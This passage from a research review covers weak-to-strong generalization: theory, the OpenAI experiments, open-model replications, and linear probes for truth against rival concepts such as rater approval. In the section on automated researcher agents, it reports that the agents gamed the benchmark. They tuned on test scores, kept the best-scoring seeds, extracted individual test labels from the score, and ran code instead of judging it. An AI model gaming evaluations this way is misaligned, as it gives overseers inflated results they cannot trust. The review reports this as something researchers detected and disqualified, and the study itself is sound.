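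This does not contradict Li and Cai's result about unlabelled data, because Xue and colleagues assume a teacher trained on correct labels using a known rule. Li and Cai show that knowing the rule removes some of the ambiguity, but nobody knows the corresponding rule for a human rater.

### Labels that point to a concept

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the idea that labels only need to single out something the model already has. It treats the strong model as a weighted mixture of concepts, each corresponding to a different way of answering. A concept's weight is its salience, in the sense of its prior probability. In this framework, the weak teacher uses the right concept but executes it badly.

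Their running example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answers in convincing pirate speech but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the pirate speech from such answers but not the factual errors.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that ordinary fine-tuning can't do this in their mathematical model. Fine-tuning moves the strong model some of the way from its original behaviour towards the teacher's. The further it moves, the more it learns to be a pirate, but the more of the teacher's mistakes it also copies.

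They propose refinement instead. They put some of the teacher's answers into a prompt as examples, have the strong model answer each training question, and then fine-tune it on the new answers. The model infers the pirate style from the examples but supplies its own facts. GPT-4o graded content and style out of 10 on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With GPT-4o-mini as the student and Llama-2-7B as the teacher, refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. Training through an intermediate model, a method from the OpenAI paper, scored 8.42 for style but only 3.79 for content.

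In the mathematics behind refinement, the error from picking a wrong concept is proportional to the ratio of that concept's prior weight to the right concept's, times a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Salience therefore affects how many examples the method needs, but it hardly matters once there are enough.

This good news depends on the assumption that the teacher's errors do not overlap with any other concept the strong model holds. Otherwise, the same formula favours whichever concept is closest to the teacher's answers. If those answers are closer to "what people would believe" than to the truth, each further example makes that concept more likely, however prominent truth was at the start. The assumption is reasonable for pirates, since John Wayne has little to do with any other persona, but much less reasonable for human raters.

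Somerstep and colleagues also object to the usual standard of success. They think weak-to-strong generalization should require the trained student to beat the strong model before training, not just the weak teacher. In their maths experiments, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak labels often made it worse.

### Finding a direction in a known subspace

In all of these models, the student's features are fixed or its concepts are already complete. The salience explanation also has to cover full fine-tuning, which changes the features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Ryoya Awano and Taiji Suzuki, is the most direct attempt to do this, and it follows training step by step.

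Each input is a list of *d* numbers that represents a prompt and a response. The correct reward is a sum over several tasks, and each task's term depends only on the input's position along one direction. The strong model's pretraining has only narrowed each task's direction down to a subspace of *s* dimensions, with *s* much smaller than *d*. The model's neurons are grouped by task, and those for the target task start out pointing in random directions within that task's subspace.

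The teacher is a small two-layer network that has learned the target task. Each neuron points almost exactly along the correct direction, and the network's output is close to the correct reward.

Training then repeats three steps:

1. The strong model generates an input, nearly always from within the target's subspace.
2. The teacher scores it, and the algorithm caps the score and puts it through a fixed nonlinear function.
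3. The strong model's neurons move slightly in whichever direction agrees better with the transformed score.

The transformation speeds up the start of training. In a space of 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.09 with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. With ordinary training on the kind of reward used in the experiments, the overlap grows at a rate proportional to its cube, which is about 0.0007. After the transformation, the rate is proportional to the overlap itself.

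Under these conditions, Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target neurons align with the correct direction after a number of examples of order *s*^(3/2), which does not depend on the full dimension *d*, ignoring logarithmic factors. For *s* = 128 that is about 1,400 examples, whereas learning the same task from inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions takes on the order of 100 million. Both figures omit unknown constants, but the gap is so large that the constants probably don't matter much.

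They also prove that the neurons for other tasks keep their directions if those tasks have enough neurons or a small enough weight in the reward. Standard fine-tuning on correct labels can destroy those directions when the tasks are similar to the target. But the two methods differ in more than their labels, because the standard method also draws its inputs from the whole space and doesn't transform the scores. Most of the advantage seems to come from drawing inputs from the right subspace.

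The only experiments are on synthetic data, with two tasks, *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128. After 10,000 steps, the target neurons that started with enough overlap and the right signs reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.0. With standard fine-tuning, the target neurons hadn't converged after 20 million steps, while neurons for the other task had drifted to an alignment of 0.8 with the target. The theorems don't cover the strong model's output layer or many shapes of reward.

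So pretraining narrows the search, and a teacher's scores are enough to complete it. The theorem does derive elicitation from the training process, but the teacher's errors limit how closely the strong model can align with the correct direction. The strong model outperforms the teacher in the sense that it learns the task while keeping other abilities, which the teacher never had. The theorem doesn't explain the puzzling result in OpenAI's experiments, where students became more accurate than their teachers on the same task the teachers had labelled.

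The setup also has no rival concept, and the teacher's errors are small deviations around the correct direction. Suppose instead that the subspace contains both "true" and "the rater approves", and that the teacher's neurons point along the latter. The strong model would learn approval just as quickly, because the proof does not depend on the teacher's direction being the intended one.

### When the student keeps the teacher's bias

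*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) allows for a misleading feature that both models represent. Its example is telling cows from camels in photographs, where cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Animals on the unusual background are the minority group. The teacher learns from a small labelled set, then labels a large set for the student. The paper assumes that the student, which is the stronger model, separates animal from background more cleanly than the teacher does.

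If the minority group makes up the same fraction of the teacher's and student's data, the student always beats the teacher, given enough of the teacher's labels. If the fractions differ, the student can do worse even with unlimited labels. Suppose the minority is 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The teacher's error from the background is proportional to the squared difference between 50% and 40%, or 0.01. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the student's error from the background is proportional to the squared difference between 10% and 40%, or 0.09. When the two groups look different enough, this ninefold increase outweighs the student's other gains.

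Similarity between the models can help or hurt, depending on the data. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a student that represents backgrounds exactly as the teacher does has the same background error as the teacher, regardless of its training data. In the example above, this would reduce the student's background error from 0.09 to 0.01. But when the minority fraction is the same in both sets, such a student keeps all of the teacher's background error, while a student with an unrelated representation of backgrounds has none.

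Experiments tested the theory on four image datasets using pairs of pretrained vision models. Students trained by biased teachers improved on their teachers when the students' data had the same imbalance as the teachers' data, but improved less when it was more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

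But this bias is still mild. In the theory, the teacher's training labels are correct apart from random noise, and the teacher relies on the background only because it has seen too few labeled examples. The background never predicts the labels better than the animal does. In the earlier sections, by contrast, the rival concept fits the raters' labels better than the intended one does.

Some theory outside the weak-to-strong setting models direct competition between a misleading feature and the intended one. In a toy model in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), increasing the scale of a misleading feature makes that feature easier for a classifier to learn, much as increasing its variance did in the two-feature example. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) drops that example's assumption that learning one feature has no effect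 on learning the other. In its model, the correct answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds (the "exclusive or"), but a simpler feature also predicts the labels. As a two-layer network trains, the simple feature competes with the correct one and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the simple feature always dominates in the end when its correlation with the labels is as strong as possible.

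In the two-feature example, training for longer recovers the truth along with the bias, but here it doesn't. The outcome depends on which feature is simpler for the network to compute, so pretraining could help if it has already taught the network to compute truth. It could equally have taught the network to compute what a rater will like.

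## Experiments that train strong models on weak models' labels

Most of that theory came after the experiments it is meant to explain, which Burns and colleagues ran in 2023. They wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody had such models, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Their language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

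### How the experiments worked

For each task, they trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the data. They then recorded its predictions on the other half.
2. The student is a large pretrained model that they fine-tuned on those predictions.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model that they fine-tuned on correct labels. It is meant to show how well the model does when it applies everything it knows to the task.

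They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. The student reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The PGR is therefore 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42.

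A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A student with a high PGR isn't necessarily accurate, because a smaller gain can produce a higher ratio if the ceiling is low. Another DINO model, whose ceiling was low, had a PGR of 0.58 even though it scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels.

### What the students recovered

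The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The chess tasks were puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

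| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies |

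Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, and it typically recovered about half of the performance gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%.

On chess, PGR fell as the student got larger. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning, so they would fail the stricter test that Somerstep and colleagues propose. Training a slightly larger model first, then using its labels to train a larger one, and so on, improved the results. The same method made little difference on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

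The reward-modelling result is hard to interpret because the "correct" labels in that task are themselves human preferences. The intended concept is therefore the rater's approval, which was the rival concept in the earlier sections. A low PGR might mean that approval was not very salient in these models, which would be good news for anyone hoping that truth is more salient. But it might also mean that preferences are noisy and hard to predict. The paper does not explain why its results differ between tasks.

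### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement on language tasks came from a change to the training objective called the auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student's prediction towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%. If α is 0.75, the student's 90% is rounded up to 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so the student's prediction changes much less. For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, which gave them time to learn from the weak labels what the task was. The rounding threshold moved so that half of the predictions in each batch became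 1, because about half of the answers in each dataset were right.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. In a few of the best cases, the student's predictions matched the correct labels more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

The confidence loss adds no information about the task except that about half of the answers are right. The extra accuracy must come from the student, so this is good evidence that the largest students already represented much of what the tasks required. But the method reinforces whatever the student learns early in training. If the student first learns to predict which answers sound convincing, the confidence loss will make it more confident in those predictions.

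### Direct tests of salience

Burns and colleagues also looked for more direct signs that the tasks were salient to their students. As the first section described, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning them. Accuracy was lower when a weak supervisor supplied the five labels, but the largest students still did about as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better.

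Five labels can hardly teach a model what makes an answer to a science question correct, so the largest models must already have had most of what they needed. However, the researchers suspect that the pretraining text contained many of these tasks in some form, which would make prompts work unusually well.

In its reward modelling experiments, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tried to make a concept more salient while keeping the weak labels the same. Before fine-tuning the student on those labels, the paper trained it to predict the text of the conversations and of all the replies, good and bad, without indicating which ones people had preferred. Earlier research had found that training a model to predict the text of online reviews gives it a prominent representation of whether a review is positive.

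The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received it too. Combining it with stopping training at the best point brought PGR to 30–40%.

This experiment comes close to testing whether training picks out the most salient concept that fits the labels, and its result fits the salience explanation's prediction. But it didn't measure how salient the concept was before and after the student trained on the extra text. That text might just have taught the student more about conversations of this kind. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have revealed something about what a good reply looks like.

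The other test built on the final-layer probes from the first section. Those probes scored 72% on the pretrained model, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with correct labels, the probe scored 78%.

Guessing would score 50% on these tasks, so full fine-tuning gained 32 points over chance and the probes on the pretrained model gained 22, which is a lot without any fine-tuning. But the 10-point gap counts against the simplest version of the salience explanation, in which the concept is already a direction in the final layer and the labels only have to identify it. The probes used only the final layer, and an earlier one might have given a better result.

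The rise from 72% to 78% suggests that weak labels do more than identify a concept the student already represents. Fine-tuning on them also changed the student's representation, making the correct answers easier to read from it, even though many of the labels were wrong. The 78% probe was also more accurate than the answers of students fine-tuned on weak labels, so these students' representations contained information about the correct answers that was missing from their own answers. A company that could get even a small set of correct labels might get more accurate answers by fitting a probe to its fine-tuned model than by using the model's own answers.

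### Which errors the students copied

The students did pick up some of their supervisors' errors. In the reward-modelling experiments, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Each example was still new to the student, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual examples.

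Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. This is not a usable method, because finding the peak requires correct labels. But the previous section's models of gradient descent predict this rise and fall in accuracy when truth is the more salient feature. The confidence loss prevented much of the fall on language tasks.

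Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

This may be because the truth becomes more salient as models grow, or because a small model's errors are hard for a large model to represent. If the second explanation is right, the trend may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues investigated this in an appendix by varying how easy the errors were to imitate.

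They started with activations that a mid-sized model had produced for a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe that could use only some of each question's activations, while the student's probe could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. Then they replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's error rate. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels.

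The activations were the same in both cases, so the student had equally good access to the right answers. Only the pattern of errors differed. This fits Li and Cai's theorem about which errors a student inherits.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned students on sets of labels that had the same error rate but errors in different places. PGR varied widely between the label sets. Students learned to reproduce errors much faster when all the errors were on the longest questions than when they came from a real weak model. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

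Finally, they made the supervisor trivial to imitate by ending every prompt with a sentence that gave the supervisor's label, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although several tasks still showed some generalization.

This result matters more than the 80% for the question of rival concepts. The pretrained students were the same as before and presumably knew just as much about the right answers, but adding one rival that was easy to read and matched the labels removed almost all of the benefit. So a student can learn a rival concept even when the intended one is very salient. A verdict written into the prompt is probably easier to use than any internal representation of a rater's opinion, though, so we can't infer from this experiment how far PGR would fall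 with a human rater.

### Two reasons the results may not carry over to people

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the situation they care about. One is imitation saliency, the worry from the first section that a future model will represent human errors much better than their student models represented a small model's errors.

This makes even the encouraging trends hard to extrapolate. Larger students copied fewer errors in the experiments, but a larger language model is usually better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. With human supervisors, making the student larger could therefore increase the salience of both the truth and the rater's mistakes, and the experiments don't show which would increase faster.

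A forum post from 2025, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, points out that the same problem could arise with AI supervisors. If the student's pretraining text had included a lot of writing by the fine-tuned supervisor, the student could easily have learned to mimic that supervisor. Good results from training one model on another's labels may therefore become harder to reproduce as AI writes more of the text on the internet.

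The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text contained many examples of humans doing tasks like those in the experiments, probably including simple science questions with answers and certainly including chess games by fairly strong players. There would be no such examples of a superhuman ability, and the model might have acquired it in a less accessible form. The forum post argues that if fine-tuning on weak labels works by making the student behave like the closest thing in its pretraining data, the student's performance should be limited to roughly the best of what that data contains.

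The AlexNet experiment was meant to address this. DINO was pretrained without labels, so it had never been shown the task, yet it still recovered 42–58% of the gap. That is reasonable evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model acquired only indirectly. The experiment doesn't help with imitation saliency, because DINO had no particular reason to represent AlexNet's mistakes either.

### Repeating the experiments with open models

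EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. They excluded four datasets on which all the models were nearly perfect. On each of the remaining 21, the student did better than its supervisor, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is not very surprising, since OpenAI also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes.

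EleutherAI also tried to exploit salience more directly. They fitted probes to the pretrained Llama's activations using the weak labels, and restricted the probes to favour whatever was prominent in the activations. They used the probes as the final classifier, to produce new labels for the student, and to discard the weak labels that differed most from the probe's predictions. All three uses mostly did worse than plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, and switching to other layers didn't help much.

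If the right answer were the most prominent of the activation features that fit the labels, these probes should have done well. Fine-tuning learned something the probes could not, which again suggests that it changes the representation as well as selecting from it.

Another method was to have the trained student relabel its training data, then train a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI notes that after many rounds, the student might converge to whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

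### When the effect appears during pretraining

If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with very little pretraining should not outperform its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. The supervisors had about a billion parameters, and the tasks were to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless.

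With the first 15 or so versions of Pythia, the students essentially never beat their supervisors. Later versions did, and performance rose with further pretraining before levelling off. The paper's theory, which assumes that pretraining has already placed the student near the right concept, also predicts an initial improvement followed by a plateau.

Yao and colleagues found that a student's final accuracy was closely related to how well a linear probe could read the concept from the pretrained model. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. Probe accuracy was also a better predictor than how well the model predicted text.

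This result supports the salience explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the two quantities are very similar by design. The students were linear classifiers on top of frozen models, so both quantities measure how well a linear classifier can do with the same activations. The absence of the effect early in pretraining is more informative. It supports the claim that the student must already represent the intended concept, but it provides little evidence about whether that concept must also be more salient than competing concepts, because the study didn't measure any.

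### Correct labels for easy questions

Training only on easy questions avoids wrong labels, but "true" and "the rater approves" then fit the labels equally well, so only salience can determine which one the model learns. Canavan and colleagues found that such training often fails when the data contain a more salient competing concept. Results are better but mixed when there is no obvious competitor.

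In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often do about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade level and how poorly a model predicts the answer. The result held when they put the training examples in the prompt, trained linear classifiers, or used a lightweight form of fine-tuning. They argue that developers may do better to collect easy data even when they care most about hard questions, since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

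Burns and colleagues had less success with chess, where they trained models on puzzles that weak human players can solve. The models improved on these and on somewhat harder puzzles, but did no better on the hardest ones than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally helped.

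Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They applied a method from educational testing to the recorded answers of thousands of language models on six datasets to estimate how difficult each question was for the models. They divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned chat models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the model did worse than before training.

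Part of the disagreement may come from small training sets. One of the datasets has only 1,170 school science questions, or 117 per level. The studies also define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty have little to do with what models find difficult. Questions with long answers were harder for models in one maths dataset, but slightly easier in a broad test of professional knowledge.

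Human difficulty is the more relevant kind for a company with a fallible rater, because it determines which labels the company can trust. The results of Hase and colleagues are encouraging for this kind of difficulty, possibly because many questions that people find hard are not especially hard for the model. If so, labels on easy questions would be enough to show the model what the task is, as the salience explanation says. The findings of Kordi and colleagues are less encouraging for questions that are hard for both the person and the model.

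### AI agents that search for better methods

Several newer methods try to make more deliberate use of what the student already knows. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, tries to improve the weak supervision by focusing on whether the strong model knows the right answer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the search by AI agents that produced the highest PGR so far.

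They gave the problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base was the student, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents shared their findings and code, and within five days they had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

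Several of their best methods rely heavily on the student's own representations. One, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with contrast-consistent search, the label-free method from the second section. This search finds a direction in the student's activations but can't determine which end means "better", so the method uses the weak labels to decide. At this step, the labels do little more than point to a concept.

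The method then trains the student briefly on the labels again, giving more weight to examples where the direction and the supervisor agree. After that, it adjusts the student without labels, rewarding confident judgements that stay the same when the two replies swap places. This last step does not protect against a salient rival to the intended concept, because a rule that always preferred the longer reply, or one that predicted which reply a rater would choose, could also earn the reward.

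Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines its label with the answer the pretrained student gives when prompted. When the supervisor seems unreliable, the student's answer dominates. A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the structure of the student's activations. EleutherAI's attempts at filtering labels had mostly failed, so the success of filtering evidently depends a lot on the details of the method, the models or the task.

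The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works in general. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Some also cheated by keeping whichever random seed scored best, and by changing one prediction at a time to work out individual test labels from the score. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, some ran the program instead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

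Results on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, allowing changes only to the methods' settings.

| Method | Chat replies to maths | Chat replies to coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method therefore transferred well to maths but only partly to coding, where its 0.47 was still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. According to Wen and colleagues, the second method failed because it relied heavily on the answers the student gives without training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

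They also tried one method, which estimates the supervisor's reliability, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. When they prompted the base model to choose between replies, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences badly, since they asked only for a one-letter answer without letting the model reason first.

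In both failures, the student's prompted judgement was poor. We would expect this if these methods amplify a concept that the student can already express, and help little when it can't. The failures don't show a general limit on methods that agents discover, since in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents working on other problems found methods that carried over to a new benchmark and to a much larger model.

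## Measurements of truth and rival concepts inside models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inferred what a student model represents from the answers it gave. Probes allow a more direct check, and researchers have used them to look for a representation of truth in many models. More recently, they have used probes to test whether models represent truth separately from what a speaker or user believes.

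### What a successful probe shows

If a probe succeeds, someone with correct labels can read the concept from the activations. Researchers usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

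A probe might learn to separate true statements from false ones without relying on anything the model learned. To test this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted four kinds of probe to simple statements about animals, using both the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and a version with random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 on the pretrained model. So at least for simple facts, the probes were reading something the model learned in pretraining.

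This doesn't mean that the model uses the information. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction in a small Llama model that separates true from false across many kinds of statement. They pushed the activations along it while the model compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. This made the right answers slightly less likely relative to the wrong ones, whereas pushing along directions that work for only one kind of statement usually made them slightly more likely. They suggest that the general direction is a blend of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the model's output.

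A successful probe also doesn't show which concept a model would learn from training. The researcher fits the probe with correct labels, so those labels determine which concept it detects. A probe for "true" and a probe for "the rater approves" could both score 1.0 on the same activations, and we still wouldn't know which of the two a model would learn from the rater's labels.

### Stored but out of reach

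Failed probes are just as easy to misread. Two papers from 2026 distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. A model represents a concept linearly if the concept's presence always adds the same pattern to the activations. The concept is linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover it from the sum of all concepts' patterns.

Suppose one activation stores two concepts, increasing by 1 when the first is present and by 2 when the second is. Its value is then 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to exactly one combination, so no information is lost. But a linear probe on a single number can only apply a cut-off. A cut-off at 1.5 detects the second concept perfectly, but no cut-off can separate the values where the first is present (1 and 3) from those where it is absent (0 and 2). The activation represents both concepts linearly, but a linear probe can recover only the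 one with the larger effect.

Something similar can happen on a larger scale when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their patterns overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes are then not enough, and that recovering the concepts requires searching, for each input separately, for a small set of concepts that adds up to the observed activations. In its experiments, this search stayed accurate when concepts appeared in new combinations, while sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that trains a second network to do the search in one step, lost accuracy.

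In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng calculate how many neurons a model needs to store *m* concepts when at most *k* are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons are enough. If a linear probe must be able to read every concept, the model needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). Doubling *k* roughly doubles the first number and roughly triples the second. They also prove that on the order of *k*² log *m* neurons are enough for linear probes, so a model can still store an enormous number of linearly readable concepts if few of them occur together. A hard technical argument presumably involves more concepts at once than "Paris is in France" does, so a linear probe may be more likely to miss one of them.

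### The evidence for a truth direction

The best-known case for a truth direction comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 probed models on plain true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. They found that a single direction separated the true statements from the false ones and also worked on other topics and sentence structures. Other researchers had meanwhile found that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on statements with "not" added.

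Bao and colleagues think this failure came from the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They worked on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its chat version. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as working, which is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

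They also used a probe trained on simple statements to filter Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. Filtering raised the share of correct answers from about 55% to 64%, but the probe still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, a 2025 paper on retraction, offers a likely reason. It argues that such probes measure what the model represents as true, which can differ from what is true. If so, a probe can't detect a mistake that the model doesn't represent as one. This limit is compatible with the salience explanation, which requires only that supervision give access to what the model already has.

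Bao and colleagues think the probes are likely to capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, since pretraining consists mostly of imitating human text. The two hardly ever differ for statements about cities or chemical symbols, so a high score on such statements doesn't show which one a probe detects.

### Harder statements and unfamiliar wording

A probe fitted on easy questions can be relied on for hard ones only if the truth direction stays the same as the questions get harder. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that it often changes. Probes trained on single facts about cities worked well on negated facts and pairs of facts, but badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations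 did contain much of the answer, but a probe trained on two-city versions scored 0.57 on the five-city statements.

Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Here even probes trained on the hardest sums did poorly, perhaps because the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, did not know the answers. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer correctly.

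The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. But the question also made the model's representation of truth more uniform across tasks. Probes trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on the simple factual tasks without the question and 1.0 with it.

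Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of statements while keeping the facts the same. They added typos, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. On simple true-or-false statements, probes scored 0.96 or higher before these changes and got steadily worse as the text became less like the model's pretraining data. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on each altered set, so the decline showed that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations themselves, not just that probes trained on the old wording failed on the new. This happened even for exam questions that the model answered correctly.

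They also found signs that larger Llama models are less robust to such changes, whereas Bao and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent truth directions. The two results may be compatible, because the first concerns odd wording and the second mostly concerns statements containing "not". But it is too early to say that truth simply becomes more salient with scale.

### True, or true XOR something else

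In January 2024 Sam Marks, who worked on the 2023 truth-direction study, reported a finding that makes it hard to explain why truth probes ever work on new data. He had been arguing with Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the study by Farquhar and colleagues. Shah had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features may also represent their exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two is true. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to refute it.

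Marks took true and false statements about cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B could detect almost perfectly the XOR of "Alice is speaking" and "there is a 'not'", meaning whether exactly one of the two holds. Marks found the same for every other pair of features he tried. This is surprising because a model might well use each feature separately but has no obvious use for their XOR. The effect may not be equally strong everywhere, since a similar test by someone else on another model got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR.

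To see the problem, suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements that don't contain "not".

| Is the statement true? | Does it contain "not"? | True XOR "not" | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

"True" and "true XOR 'not'" have the same values in the two training rows and opposite values in the other two. Both features therefore fit the training labels, so the researcher can't use the labels to identify the right one, and they don't steer the probe toward it. The same problem arises if "not" is replaced by any other feature that stays constant in the training data, such as the topic or the speaker, and a model represents a huge number of those.

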